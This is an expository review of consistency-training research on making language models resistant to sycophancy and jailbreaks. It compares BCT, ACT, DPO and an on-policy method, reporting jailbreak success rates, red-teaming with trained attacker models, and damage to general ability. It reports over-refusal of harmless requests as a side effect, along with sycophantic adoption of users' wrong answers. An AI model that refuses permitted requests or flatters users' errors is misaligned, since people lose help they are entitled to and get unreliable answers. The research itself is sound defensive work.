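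Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The first was Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which others had developed to reduce sycophancy. The model answers a plain question, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer when the user adds a wrong opinion. Similarly, the model refuses a plainly worded harmful request and learns to repeat that refusal when the request comes inside a jailbreak.

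Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead minimises the average squared distance between the model's internal activations on the altered prompt and the starting model's activations on the plain one. It uses only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, so it suits prompts with added text. A paraphrase may share few tokens with the original, which would leave ACT little to compare, whereas BCT needs only the two prompts and an answer.

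On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the ACT model answered 88.3%. These rates come from fewer than 200 requests, so each has a margin of error of several points.

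Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO on the same problem, using the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one. DPO often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as BCT did, but it increased over-refusal more. It worked extremely well against sycophancy on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DPO can therefore teach a model to ignore a change in the prompt if the preference pairs include that change, though how well it works varies by model.

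BCT did not reduce general ability, as scores on a broad knowledge test stayed the same or rose slightly. The jailbreak results combine types seen in training with new ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carried over to the new types.

Some of the over-refusal may come from the training pairs. Consistency training assumes that both prompts in a pair deserve the same answer. If someone rewords a dangerous request into a harmless general question, and the pair still goes into the training set, the model learns to refuse the harmless question. Checking that both prompts mean the same thing therefore matters as much in training as in testing. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, but that filter would keep a pair whose altered version had become harmless. They expect adding examples of good answers to harmless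 requests to reduce over-refusal, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that SFT on fixed answers leads models to memorise the surface forms in the training data. In their alternative, the model being trained writes its own answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the starting model, which sees the plain prompt, then scores each token of that answer:

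log π(token | altered prompt) − log π_frozen(token | plain prompt)

Both probabilities depend on the tokens already written. Training lowers the average difference between them, which discourages the model from writing text to which the frozen copy assigns low probability. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes, rather than relying on a fixed set of answers.

The new method cut sycophancy, measured as the rate at which three models adopted a user's wrong answer, from 15.4% to 8.1%, while SFT cut it to 11.2%. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each protected model. This is a better test of unfamiliar wordings because the attacker can move away from those used in training. The new method still held in about 99% of cases. Their figures for BCT conflict. In the abstract, it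 held 87% of the time on average, but in the results section, the attacker succeeded 5% of the time on average. The new method did better than BCT on either figure, but the size of its lead is unclear.

The new method also did less damage to general ability than BCT. After jailbreak training with BCT, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. BCT also made that model refuse significantly more harmless requests. The new method's main drawback is computing time, since every training step needs new answers and a second model to score them.

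Consistency training sometimes helps with problems it didn't train on. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. In one experiment, they took models that behaved badly under a particular system prompt and trained them to respond as they would without it. The bad behaviour also became less common under paraphrases of that prompt, which is direct evidence of transfer to new wordings. But the choice of what to keep consistent matters, because methods that matched internal activity made a Gemma model worse at handling repeated rejection by a user.

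All of these methods depend on the model already behaving well on the plain prompt. If an assistant wrongly converts 350 °F to 197 °C when asked plainly, consistency training will teach it to give the same wrong temperature however people phrase the question. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines this problem in more depth. According to Gautam and colleagues' summary of the paper, consistency training can reinforce misaligned behaviour that a model already has.
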